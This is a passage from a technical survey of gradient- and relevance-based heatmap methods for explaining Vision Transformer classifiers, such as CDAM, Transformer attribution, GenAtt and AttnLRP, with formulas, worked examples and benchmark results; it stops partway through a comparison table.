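In the four-token example, again without LayerNorm, this gives the same map as before, with values of 8, 0, −2 and −2. Their mean is 1, which equals the logit.

The derivation holds only approximately if the model averages before normalizing. LayerNorm then divides by the averaged vector's standard deviation, which depends on all the patches. Splitting the logit among the patches requires treating this standard deviation as a constant, and LayerNorm's learned offset doesn't belong to any patch.

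Many newer designs, such as the Swin Transformer, also lack a class token, and their last layer already outputs a spatial grid. Nishankar and colleagues apply Grad-CAM directly to that layer, but the method localizes objects poorly on models with linear attention. The grid often has only 7 by 7 cells, half the resolution of ViT-Base in each direction.

*TS-CAM* (2021) (short for "token semantic coupled attention map") also gets class-specific values from the patch tokens, but joins them with the class token's attention. Let $s^c_n$ be the score of patch token $n$ for class $c$, and $\bar a_n$ the class token's attention to that patch, averaged over heads and blocks. Multiplying the two gives

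$$L^c_n = \bar a_n\, s^c_n .$$

TS-CAM's attention is the same for every class, so only the token scores distinguish one class from another. If a dog patch and a cat patch both have an attention of 0.4, and their scores for "dog" are 3 and −1, the map's values are 1.2 and −0.4. The attention is meant to help the map cover the whole object. In a model trained through the class token alone, no training signal reaches the last layer's patch tokens. TS-CAM therefore needs a network trained to classify from those tokens and, like the original CAM, cannot explain an arbitrary existing classifier.

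TS-CAM is mainly a method for locating objects without box annotations. *Discriminative Sampling of Proposals in Self-Supervised Transformers for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) used it as a baseline and displayed its attention maps head by head. Different parts of the object appeared in different blocks, but averaging all the maps could also include background, which the class-specific scores had to suppress. The example images support combining the attention maps with these scores, but they do not show whether the product reflects what the classifier used.

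### Two methods called Grad-CAM

The name "Grad-CAM" also refers to a method that uses no token features. In their experiments on ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues avoided the zero-gradient problem by treating the attention heads of the last block as channels. For each of the 12 heads, they took the class token's row of the attention matrix, removed the class token's own column and reshaped the rest into a grid. With $a^h_n$ for the attention of head $h$ to patch $n$, the map is

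$$\alpha^c_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a^h_n}, \qquad L^c_n = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha^c_h\, a^h_n\Big).$$

This version can only combine the 12 attention maps. A patch that gets almost no attention from any head stays dark, whatever its token contains. If all 12 weights are negative, the whole map is blank because attention is never negative. The token version combines 768 grids of positive and negative values, so it has neither restriction.

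Averaging also loses different information in the two versions. Suppose an image has only two patches, and a head gives 0.5 of its attention to one showing a dog and 0.4 to one showing a cat. The gradients of the "dog" logit with respect to these attention weights are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so the head contributes 0.5 and 0.4 to the heatmap, and the two animals look almost equally relevant. Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient would instead give 1.5 and −0.4. The token version averages the gradients separately for each of the 768 dimensions, so a dog and a cat can still be told apart if their tokens differ.

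Chefer's team compared this baseline's maps with object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images. Its mean intersection over union was 40.8%, below the 46.4% for the last block's raw attention and the 55.4% for attention rollout. It also did worse than both in a test that removed the most relevant pixels first and measured how fast accuracy fell. But it was the only baseline whose maps clearly changed with the class.

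These results provide little evidence about the token version. In the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, that version had the highest Pointing Game score of 13 methods on ViT-B/16 (93%, against 61% for a random point). The two studies used different images and measures, so the difference between the versions may not explain the whole gap, but it would be misleading to judge Grad-CAM on Transformers in general by the weak baseline.

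Other published numbers differ even more. *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) reports an intersection over union of 0.065 with ImageNet's bounding boxes for a Grad-CAM baseline on ViT-Base. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) reports 0.537 for the pytorch-grad-cam version on DeiT-Small, a smaller Vision Transformer. The two studies used different models and different thresholds for turning a map into a box, 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A low threshold keeps more of the map, which favours overlap with large objects.

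### Gradient times activation before the last attention step

Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM), from Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use the same layer as the token version of Grad-CAM but skip the averaging. With $T_n$ for the normalized token of patch $n$ as it enters the last attention step,

$$L^c_n = \sum_k T_{n,k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T_{n,k}} .$$

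This is the HiResCAM formula applied to tokens. CDAM has no final ReLU, so evidence against the class stays visible as negative values.

Brocki and colleagues found that normalized tokens worked far better than the same tokens before LayerNorm. This is because a patch token entering the last block can affect the logit only through its normalized version, which stays the same when every number in the token is multiplied by the same positive factor. Gradient times activation measures how the logit responds to this scaling, so before LayerNorm it is zero for every patch, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that LayerNorm uses for numerical stability.

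CDAM's name comes from its close relation to attention. Consider a single head without bias terms, in which patch $n$ has the attention weight $a_n$, the score $s_n$ before the softmax and the value vector $v_n$. The head adds $o = \sum_m a_m v_m$ to the class token's information. Let $g_n = v_n \cdot \partial S_c/\partial o$, which measures how strongly the patch's value vector pushes the logit up or down, and let $\bar g = \sum_m a_m g_m$ be its attention-weighted average. The chain rule gives

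$$L^c_n = a_n\big[\,g_n + s_n\,(g_n - \bar g)\,\big].$$

The first term is the patch's attention multiplied by the effect of its content. The second comes from the key, since changing the token also changes how much attention it receives. Both terms contain $a_n$, so a patch that receives no attention has a score of zero.

Brocki's team observed these zeros in their experiments and concluded that the second term must vanish, though they admitted they had no theoretical argument for it. The formula shows that it need not vanish, because the derivative of a softmax is proportional to $a_n$. CDAM is therefore more than attention scaled by the relevance of each patch's content, and the second term can dominate when $s_n$ is large.

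To test whether the maps depend on the class, the researchers trained a linear classifier on a fixed, self-supervised Vision Transformer and selected 1,000 ImageNet photographs containing several kinds of object. They blurred the pixels in order of importance for one class, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and recorded that class's logit as they did so. The area between the two curves was 632 for CDAM (higher is better). They then repeated the test with the map for another object in the picture, which would give the same score if the maps did not depend on the class.

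CDAM's score fell by 739, to about −107, so the second map partly reversed the order of importance. For relevance propagation, which multiplies attention by its gradients, the score was 643 with the right map and fell by only 293 with the wrong one. Signed maps have an advantage here because negative values on the other object move its pixels to the end of the ranking.

Despite its class sensitivity, CDAM was less faithful than two other methods on 1,000 random ImageNet images. It scored 623 on the same blurring test, compared with 957 for relevance propagation and 771 for the plain attention map, which is the same for every class. Most of these images probably have one main object, so a method can do well by finding that object without distinguishing classes. A smoothed version of CDAM, which averages over tokens with added noise, scored 890.

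### Adding maps from every block

CDAM covers only the class token's last look at the patches, but the class token collects information in every block. The Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map (DAAM) of Liao and colleagues computes one map per block and adds them up. In block $\ell$, the attention step sums the weighted value vectors, $o_\ell = \sum_n a_{\ell,n} v_{\ell,n}$, which discards their positions. DAAM keeps the terms of this sum separate and weights their dimensions by the gradient of the logit:

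$$C^c_\ell = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_\ell}, \qquad L^c_n = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C^c_{\ell,k}\big)\, a_{\ell,n}\, v_{\ell,n,k} .$$

Without the ReLU, the map for the last block would be $a_n g_n$, the first term of the CDAM formula. The ReLU is meant to exclude negative effects on the logit, but it acts on the gradient weights, not on their products with the entries of the value vectors, and those entries can be negative. Suppose a patch has an attention weight of 0.5, a value vector of (−1, −2) and gradient weights of 2 and −3. Its contribution is $0.5\,(-2 + 6) = 2$. The ReLU sets the second weight to zero, so DAAM assigns the patch $0.5 \cdot (-2) = -1$, and it appears to count against the class it supported.

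Liao and colleagues tested localization on the ImageNet validation images that each model classified correctly. They drew a box around the largest region above the threshold and compared it with the annotated box. The table shows the average intersection over union for three Vision Transformers.

| Method | DeiT-Small | CaiT-S24 | T2T-ViT-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 56.5% | 42.4% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 53.7% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
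| Score-CAM | 51.9% | 38.1% | 52.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.2% | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| LayerCAM | 18.1% | 22.9% | 29.4% |

DAAM was best on all three models, but its lead over Grad-CAM was only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. LayerCAM performed very poorly, possibly because it discards negative gradients. This makes sense when activations cannot be negative, but with signed token features it can drop positive contributions and keep negative ones. The experiment does not isolate this cause, and DAAM did well despite a similar flaw.

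Attention-Guided CAM, by Leem and Seo, also adds up maps from every block, but it gathers the gradients along the skip connections. Let $z'_{\ell,0}$ be the class token in block $\ell$ after the attention step, and $z_{\ell,0}$ the class token at the end of the block. The gradient passes from block to block as

$$\beta_L = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z'_{L,0}}, \qquad \beta_\ell = \beta_{\ell+1}\,\frac{\partial z_{\ell,0}}{\partial z'_{\ell,0}} .$$

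In every later block, this path goes through the feed-forward layer but skips the attention step. It therefore doesn't capture how the information a class token gathers in block 5 can change which patches it attends to in block 6.

From $\beta_\ell$, the method computes the gradient $\alpha^h_\ell$ for the class token's attention row in each head. It then multiplies this by the attention scores, rescaled with a sigmoid function $\sigma$ instead of the softmax:

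$$L^c = \sum_{\ell}\sum_h \sigma\big(s^h_\ell\big) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha^h_\ell\big).$$

Leem and Seo chose the sigmoid because the softmax exaggerates the largest scores and can produce isolated bright spots on plain backgrounds. For three patches with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while the sigmoid gives 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. The model still uses the softmax, and only the heatmap uses the sigmoid. The third patch therefore gets about 2% of the attention in the model but a weight of 0.50 out of a possible 1 in the heatmap.

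The paper argues that the map remains faithful because the gradients with respect to the two versions are approximately equal. This requires the ratio of the softmax's slope to the sigmoid's slope to be close to 1. In the example, the ratio is about 6.5 for the first patch, 1.0 for the second and 0.06 for the third, so the assumption can fail badly.

On correctly classified ImageNet images with ViT-Base, Attention-Guided CAM had an intersection over union of 0.521 with the annotated boxes, compared with 0.360 for attention rollout and 0.203 for the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. The relevance method's boxes were more precise than Attention-Guided CAM's (0.911 against 0.830) but covered much less of the object, with a recall of 0.218 against 0.628. All three methods used a threshold of 0.5, which favours broad maps like those the sigmoid produces. In a test that removed pixels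 in order of relevance, where only the ranking matters, Attention-Guided CAM led the relevance method by less, scoring 0.369 against 0.340.

### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

All these maps place a token's value over the patch it started from, although attention has since mixed in information from other patches. Even small exchanges add up over many layers. If each of the 11 attention steps before the last block of ViT-Base replaced 10% of a token's content, and none of the original content returned through other tokens, $0.9^{11}$, or about 31%, would still come from the token's own patch. Real networks do not mix this evenly, so the figure is only an illustration.

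A bright cell over empty sky can therefore have several explanations. The classifier may be using the sky, or the token at that position may hold information about the bird beside it. A last-layer map looks the same in either case, but covering the sky and rerunning the model would help distinguish them. Leem and Seo attribute such bright spots to the softmax and to similar pixels attending to one another, which is plausible but does not rule out that the token holds information about the bird.

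Computing maps from every block does not solve this, because DAAM and Attention-Guided CAM still assign the value of a token in block 9, for example, to its original patch without tracing where its content came from. Liao and colleagues describe an image in which the highlighted region reaches a spider's back by block 6 and its hind legs from block 10 onward. The maps show which positions contributed evidence to the class token in each block, but by block 10 the tokens over the legs may contain information about the whole spider.

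Token positions remain informative after attention mixes the tokens. In the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, 56% of the total value in the Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16 fell within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map, so the last layer's tokens usually stay near the relevant content. Wall and colleagues expect earlier layers to preserve location better, but those layers are further from the logit. A method that keeps the last layer's class information and also recovers the location has to pass the map's values backward through the attention steps that mixed the tokens.

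## Relevance combined with attention gradients

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues developed a method, which they later called Transformer attribution, that produces a different map for each class and traces information back through every attention step. It runs LRP from the class score down through the network only to find how much relevance each attention weight receives. It then multiplies these relevances by gradients and combines the results across blocks, much as attention rollout combines attention matrices.

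### Relevance for each attention weight

Relevance starts as a one-hot vector for the chosen class and passes through the linear layers under a modified positive-only rule. The usual rule suits ReLU networks, whose activations are never negative, but Vision Transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that can give negative outputs. A negative input with a negative weight raises the next neuron's output, so the modified rule counts every input whose product with its weight is positive. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and −1 with weights 1 and −3, the contributions are 2 and 3. The usual rule assigns all the relevance to the first input, while the modified rule assigns 40% to the first and 60% to the second.

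Skip connections and the product of the attention matrix and the value vectors each combine two computed quantities instead of an input and a fixed weight. In both cases, relevance has to go to both quantities, and the basic rule causes problems:

- At a skip connection, it conserves relevance but can produce huge values. If the skip path carries 100 and the layer adds −99, the result is 1. A relevance of 1 then becomes 100 for the skip path and −99 for the layer.
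- At an attention product, it assigns the full relevance to the attention matrix and the full relevance again to the value vectors, so the total doubles.

Chefer's team therefore rescale the relevances $R^u$ and $R^v$ of the two quantities. With $R$ for the relevance that arrives from above,

$$\bar R^{u} = R^{u}\cdot\frac{\left|\sum R^{u}\right|}{\left|\sum R^{u}\right|+\left|\sum R^{v}\right|}\cdot\frac{\sum R}{\sum R^{u}},$$

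and likewise for $v$. The two totals now add up to the incoming relevance, and neither can be negative. At an attention product, each side gets half. In the skip example, the skip path gets 100/199, or about 0.503, and the layer gets 0.497. The values are no longer huge, but the layer that lowered the result now has positive relevance. The rescaling buys stability partly by discarding signs.

### Gradients and the product across blocks

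At the attention matrix of head $h$ in block $\ell$, the method now has a matrix of relevances $R^h_\ell$ and a matrix of gradients $\nabla A^h_\ell$ of the class score. It combines them as

$$E_\ell = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^h_\ell \odot R^h_\ell\big)^+, \qquad C = (I+E_L)(I+E_{L-1})\cdots(I+E_1),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero. The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, without that token's own column.

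The gradient makes the map depend on the class, whereas a map made from positive-only relevance depends little on it. Taking the positive part keeps only the attention weights that appear to support the class. Averaging then merges the heads, giving more weight to those that affect the class score more. The identity matrix and the product across blocks serve the same purposes as in rollout.

The gradient can separate the classes only because the relevance is crude. If the method used the basic rule, in its general form for nonlinear layers, throughout the network, the relevance of an attention weight would be the weight times its gradient, divided by the logit. Multiplying by the gradient again would square the gradient, so for a positive logit no entry would be negative, and taking the positive part would remove nothing. The positive-only rule and the rescaling leave much less sign information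 in the relevance than the basic rule would, and multiplying by the gradient restores some of it.

Transformer attribution borrows from Grad-CAM the idea of weighting an internal map by the gradient of a class score, but is closer to HiResCAM in not averaging that gradient over positions. It propagates relevance backward from the class, rather than from a CAM computed at the last layer, and applies the gradients at the attention matrices along the way. Conservation holds only for the LRP pass, so the values in the finished heatmap are not shares of the logit.

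### Tests on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues compared the method with several baselines on ViT-Base. In one test, a variant of deletion, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in the ImageNet validation images, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. In another, they turned each map into an object mask by keeping the values above its mean and measured the overlap with object outlines on the 4,276 images mentioned earlier. In the table, "Partial LRP" refers to the relevance of the last attention matrix, without further propagation.

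| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95% |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94% |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42% |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37% |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82% |
| LRP to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89% |

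Transformer attribution was best on all three measures, although it led rollout by only about one point when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Some of the baselines were weak, including the Grad-CAM version from the previous section. For LRP to the pixels, it hardly mattered whether the most or least relevant pixels were removed first, so its ranking was almost uninformative. That baseline used standard rules without the modifications above, so the result is evidence against those rules on this model, not against LRP in general.

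When the researchers drew maps for the correct label instead of the predicted class, Transformer attribution's two areas improved to 16.04 and 55.04, while the scores for partial LRP did not change. In photographs with two kinds of object, Transformer attribution gave clearly different maps for the two classes. The method also worked on the text of movie reviews, where the language model BERT split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the maps assigned the two pieces to opposite sentiments.

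The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Using the attention matrix in place of its gradient lowered the intersection over union from 61.95% to 59.88%. Using only the last block lowered it to 59.93%. The method therefore kept most of its performance on this test when either class gradients or the tracing of information through earlier blocks was removed. The test probably understates the value of the gradients, since images with one main object barely test class sensitivity.

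### A successor without LRP

LRP requires a special implementation of every layer in the network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped it and used the attention matrix itself in place of its relevance:

$$E_\ell = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^h_\ell \odot A^h_\ell\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + E_\ell R .$$

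$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first block to the last. Since $R + E_\ell R = (I+E_\ell)R$, the result is the same kind of product as before. Some later work calls this method GenAtt.

If the basic LRP rule started from the logit, it would assign each attention weight a relevance equal to the weight times its gradient, so GenAtt gets a form of signed relevance without an LRP pass. The gradient also depends on the value vectors, which rollout ignores. In the last block, the gradient for a patch's attention weight is the quantity $g_n$ from the CDAM formula, so each head contributes $a_n g_n$ if that product is positive. GenAtt leaves out the second CDAM term, which describes how the patch's key affects its attention.

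As an example, take a class token, a dog patch and a cat patch, in that order, and explain the logit for "dog". Suppose that after the earlier blocks

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.5 in the bottom row means that the cat patch's token has taken in information from the dog patch. In the last block, only the class token's row of attention can affect the logit. Suppose there are two heads:

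| | Attention to dog patch | Gradient | Attention to cat patch | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The products for head 1 are 1 and −0.3, and the positive part turns the second into 0. For head 2, they are 0.2 and 0.6. Let the gradients for the class token's attention to itself be zero. Averaging the heads gives a class-token row of (0, 0.6, 0.3), and the other rows of $E$ are zero. The update adds

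$$0.6\,(0,\,1,\,0) + 0.3\,(0,\,0.5,\,1) = (0,\,0.75,\,0.3)$$

to the class token's row of $R$, which becomes (1, 0.95, 0.3). The heatmap assigns 0.95 to the dog patch and 0.3 to the cat patch. Of the 0.95, 0.2 came from earlier blocks, 0.6 directly from the dog patch's token, and 0.15 from dog information held in the cat patch's token. Averaging the raw attention in this block would instead have favoured the cat patch's token, by 0.45 to 0.35.

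On ViT-Base, GenAtt scored almost the same as Transformer attribution. GenAtt's area was 17.32 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 54.61 when the least relevant were. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary here, which is fair for these two methods because they differ only in the relevance.

### Cross-attention between images and text

In some Transformers, one set of tokens attends to another, which is called cross-attention. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, uses it to exchange information between text and image tokens. DETR, an object detector, has query tokens that each attend to the image to detect one object. Transformer attribution has no rule for cross-attention.

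GenAtt keeps a separate relevance matrix for each pair of token sets. The matrices within a set start as the identity. The matrix from text to image, $R_{ti}$, starts at zero because no text token contains image information yet. When text tokens attend to image tokens, with gradient-weighted attention $E$, the update is

$$R_{ti} \leftarrow R_{ti} + \bar R_{tt}^{\top}\, E\, \bar R_{ii} .$$

The matrices on either side of $E$ account for earlier mixing within the text and within the image. The bar means that GenAtt subtracts the identity, rescales each remaining row to add up to 1, and adds the identity back. Without this step, the mixing would contribute little, because multiplying by gradients tends to make the values small. Further rules track how text tokens share image information among themselves and how text information returns to them through the image tokens. If the answer is read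 from a class token among the text, that token's row of $R_{ti}$ is the heatmap over the image.

The researchers used the maps for DETR's detections as object masks on 5,000 COCO images. Average precision was 13.1 for GenAtt, 7.2 for Transformer attribution and 0.1 for rollout. Even the best score was low, although the researchers had lowered the overlap required for a correct mask from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out results for small objects. Transformer attribution used only the last cross-attention map, so the gap between it and GenAtt mainly measures the value of the new rules.

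The LXMERT test removed image tokens for 10,000 questions. When the most relevant tokens were removed first, the area under the curve was 51.10 for GenAtt and 52.75 for Transformer attribution (lower is better). Adding LRP to GenAtt left this score at 51.10 and slightly worsened the score for removing the least relevant tokens first, from 63.24 to 62.41. The differences are small partly because the model can still answer some questions from the text alone.

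### CheferCAM and Graph-CAM

Some papers call these methods CAMs, although neither propagates a class activation map. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses "CheferCAM" for GenAtt and "Attn×Grad" for Transformer attribution. The second label is confusing because GenAtt is the method that multiplies attention by its gradient. The reported timings are also confusing. On one model, Attn×Grad took 0.65 seconds per image and CheferCAM took 6.20, although Transformer attribution would be expected to be slower because it includes an LRP pass. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which formula the software computed.

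The results in the DEX-AR paper also show that the early rankings transfer poorly to other models. On LLaVA-1.5, which writes text about images, the best intersection over union with the objects in PASCAL VOC images was 21.0% for CheferCAM, 24.2% for Attn×Grad, 28.9% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for DEX-AR. These tests come from a paper proposing a competing method, and they use a much larger kind of model than the one Transformer attribution was designed for.

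*A graph-transformer for whole slide image classification* (Zheng, Gindra et al., 2022) introduces Graph-CAM, which applies Transformer attribution to microscope slides of lung tissue. A slide can contain thousands of patches, too many for an ordinary Transformer. The model therefore links neighbouring patches in a graph, passes information between them, and pools them into a few hundred nodes, which become the Transformer's tokens. Graph-CAM computes a relevance for each pooled node and uses the pooling weights to map it back to the patches. Patches with the same pooling weights get the same value, even if only one of them contained the evidence.

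On 20 slides, the maps overlapped well with the tumour regions one pathologist had drawn. The mean intersection over union was 0.817, using the best threshold for each slide, which can't be chosen without the pathologist's drawing. The best thresholds were 0.6 and 0.2 in the two examples the researchers describe in detail, although the researchers report that overlap was fairly stable across thresholds. They caution that the maps may not be interpretable when the model predicts the wrong class.

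Relevance maps can also serve as a training target. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned classifiers so that their maps covered the object instead of the background. With three images for each of 500 classes, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural images, but slightly lowered it on ordinary ImageNet images. The improvement suggests that the maps capture something about how the classifiers use backgrounds. However, when the training did not include a term to preserve the classifiers' predictions, the maps came to resemble the object outlines while accuracy collapsed.

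### Negative evidence and averaged heads

Both methods set negative products to zero before averaging the heads. A patch that counts against the class therefore looks the same as a patch with no effect. In the worked example, the cat patch contributed −0.3 in one head and 0.6 in the other. The signed average is 0.15, but setting the negative value to zero gives 0.3. If the second contribution had been 0.3, the two would have cancelled, but the map would still have shown 0.15.

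Chefer and colleagues criticized rollout for accumulating contributions that should have cancelled out. Setting negative values to zero only partly addresses this criticism, because no negative values remain to cancel the positive ones. It is still useful because the method multiplies matrices across blocks, and two negative entries on the same path would otherwise produce a positive one. Graph-CAM's published formula does not set negative values to zero, so a literal implementation would have this problem.

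Averaging the heads is easier to justify here than in rollout, because the gradient already reduces the weight of heads that hardly affect the class. Averaging still hides disagreement between heads and lets unhelpful ones add noise. Bousselham and colleagues instead filter the heads, giving more weight to those whose largest gradient on image tokens exceeds their largest gradient on text tokens. On LLaVA, this raised the log ratio of heatmap intensity inside the object to intensity outside it from 1.64 to 3.64. They tested the filter on their own gradient maps. It needs text tokens for comparison, so it does not carry over directly to an image classifier like ViT-Base.

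### The fixed weight of the skip path

The identity matrix gives the skip path a weight of 1 in every block, while the weight of the attention path depends on the size of the gradients. A change that does not affect the predicted class can therefore change the heatmap. Suppose one patch reaches the class token through a single attention step with a weight of 0.3, and another through two steps with weights of 0.5 each, so the paths have total weights of 0.3 and 0.25. Doubling the weights and biases of the final linear layer doubles every logit and every gradient but leaves the order of the classes unchanged. In GenAtt, the paths then have weights of 0.6 and 1, so the second patch now receives more relevance than the first.

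Small gradients cause the opposite problem. If every row of $E_\ell$ adds up to 0.01 in a 12-block model, the paths with one attention step have a total weight of 0.12, and those with two steps have only 0.0066. The heatmap is then little more than the sum of the class token's rows from each block. It places each token's value over the token's original patch and hardly corrects for mixing in earlier blocks, although the matrices are multiplied to make that correction. GenAtt rescales the accumulated attention before cross-attention, but not in models that use only self-attention.

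Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, replace the fixed weight with one estimated from the model:

$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde E R, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{avg}\!\left(\frac{(\nabla Y\odot Y)^+}{(\nabla Y\odot Y)^+ + (\nabla Y'\odot Y')^+}\right).$$

Here $Y$ contains the tokens before the attention step, $Y'$ contains the output of that step, and $\tilde E$ is the gradient-weighted attention with each row rescaled to sum to 1. If gradient times activation were 0.6 for every entry of $Y$ and 0.2 for every entry of $Y'$, $\alpha$ would be 0.75, and three quarters of the updated relevance would come from the skip path. Doubling all the logits no longer changes the map, because the factor of two cancels in both $\alpha$ and $\tilde E$. However, all tokens in a block share one value of $\alpha$, even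 if the class token depends much more on attention than a background patch does.

They tested the method on 10,000 visual questions, using models built on CLIP's pretrained image and text encoders. When they removed question words in order of relevance, the estimated weights did better than fixed weights of one half each. The method also did better than GenAtt on the words and better than rollout on the image patches, but they do not claim an improvement over GenAtt on the patches. They show the gains as curves without giving the areas under them, and acknowledge that the method takes longer to compute. The evidence for estimated weights comes mainly from text, so it is unclear how much they would improve heatmaps for an image classifier.

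## Propagation rules that conserve relevance through attention

Transformer attribution and GenAtt produce heatmaps whose values are not shares of the logit. Other researchers still aimed for conservation and looked for rules that suit each operation in a Transformer. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) first examined which operations break conservation. By default, they used gradient times activation, which equals the basic LRP rule on ReLU networks.

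### Operations that lose or inflate relevance

Whether gradient times activation conserves relevance depends on how a layer responds to scaling. Suppose that multiplying all of a layer's inputs $x_i$ by $t$ multiplies each output $y_j$ by $t^k$. A standard result (Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions) then gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = k\, y_j ,$$

so the inputs receive $k$ times the relevance of the outputs. Linear layers without biases and ReLUs have $k = 1$ and conserve relevance. Several operations in a Transformer block do not:

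- Products of attention weights and values have $k = 2$, because both factors depend on the image. This is the doubling that Chefer's team corrected by rescaling. For example, an attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 4 gives 2, but gradient times activation assigns 2 to each factor.
- LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation gives $k = 0$, so the relevances of the inputs almost cancel out, as with CDAM on tokens before LayerNorm. Ali's team show that only a share of $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var})$ survives, where $\epsilon$ is LayerNorm's small stabilizing constant. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, this is about a millionth.
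- Softmax has no fixed $k$. Doubling scores of 2 and 0 changes the attention weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02, so the gain or loss of relevance depends on the image.

These effects combine in an attention head. Take a head with two patches whose scores are 2 and 0. As in the CDAM formula, let $g_n$ measure how strongly the value vector of patch $n$ pushes the logit up or down, and let it be 3 for one patch and −1 for the other. The head's output has a relevance of $0.88 \cdot 3 - 0.12 \cdot 1 = 2.52$. Gradient times activation assigns 2.52 to the value vectors and another 0.84 each to the keys and the query, which makes 4.20. For any head without bias terms,

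$$R_{\text{values}} + R_{\text{keys}} + R_{\text{query}} = R_{\text{output}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(s, g),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_a$ is the covariance between scores and effects, weighted by attention. The extra term is positive if the patches with the highest scores are also the ones that support the class most, and negative in the opposite case. Ali and colleagues conclude that an explanation can overrepresent some heads and underrepresent others.

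### Holding attention weights and divisors constant

The remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants while propagating relevance. Attention then becomes a linear layer, so the basic rule applies. When an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the value receives all 2 units of relevance and the weight receives none. In the two-patch head, the value vectors receive 2.64 and −0.12, which add up to the correct total of 2.52.

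The rules also treat LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. Suppose a token has the entries 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalized entries are 1 and −1. Suppose also that the first normalized entry has a relevance of 2 and the second has a relevance of 0. With a constant divisor, the first normalized entry is $(3 - 1)/2$, so the 3 contributes 1.5 to it and the 1 contributes −0.5. The original entries therefore receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Unmodified gradients would give both entries almost no relevance.

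Both rules are easy to program. The software treats the attention weights and divisors as constants during the backward pass, then computes gradient times input. This took 0.012 seconds per movie review, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradients.

To check conservation, Ali's team compared the output score with the sum of the input relevances for a text classifier and for a graph Transformer that recognizes handwritten digits. With the new rules, the sums followed the scores closely, apart from mild deviations that probably came from biases. With unmodified gradients, the sums on the digits were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

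The LayerNorm rule contributed most to the improvement. In one experiment on short movie reviews, the researchers began with an empty sentence, added the words in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The area was 0.847 with unmodified gradients, 0.855 when attention weights were treated as constants, 0.907 when LayerNorm divisors were, and 0.908 when both were. The researchers tested models on text, molecules and digits, but did not test a standard Vision Transformer.

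Treating attention weights as constants also means that queries and keys get no relevance. The heatmap therefore shows which content a head passed on, but not why one patch received more attention than another.

### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well. At a product, it gives each factor half of the relevance. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, each factor receives 1. The even split comes from Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The product is zero until both factors are present, so the factor added last contributes all of it, and each factor is last in half of the orders.

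For the softmax, they use a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores. If $a_n$ is the attention weight of patch $n$ and $s_n$ its score, the score receives

$$R_{s_n} = s_n\Big(R_{a_n} - a_n \sum_m R_{a_m}\Big).$$

These values generally do not add up to the relevance of the attention weights, and a bias term absorbs the difference. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because the softmax of $N$ zeros is $1/N$ rather than zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores. They count the absorbed relevance as preserved, since LRP can treat a bias as an extra neuron. They also warn that most ways of forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can cause severe numerical instability.

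For LayerNorm's division, they use a Taylor expansion around zero to derive an identity rule, under which every entry keeps its relevance. Ali's team gets the same result by treating the divisor as a constant, so the two methods differ mainly in how they handle attention, as the two-patch head shows.

| Rule | Values | Keys | Query | Total (output: 2.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
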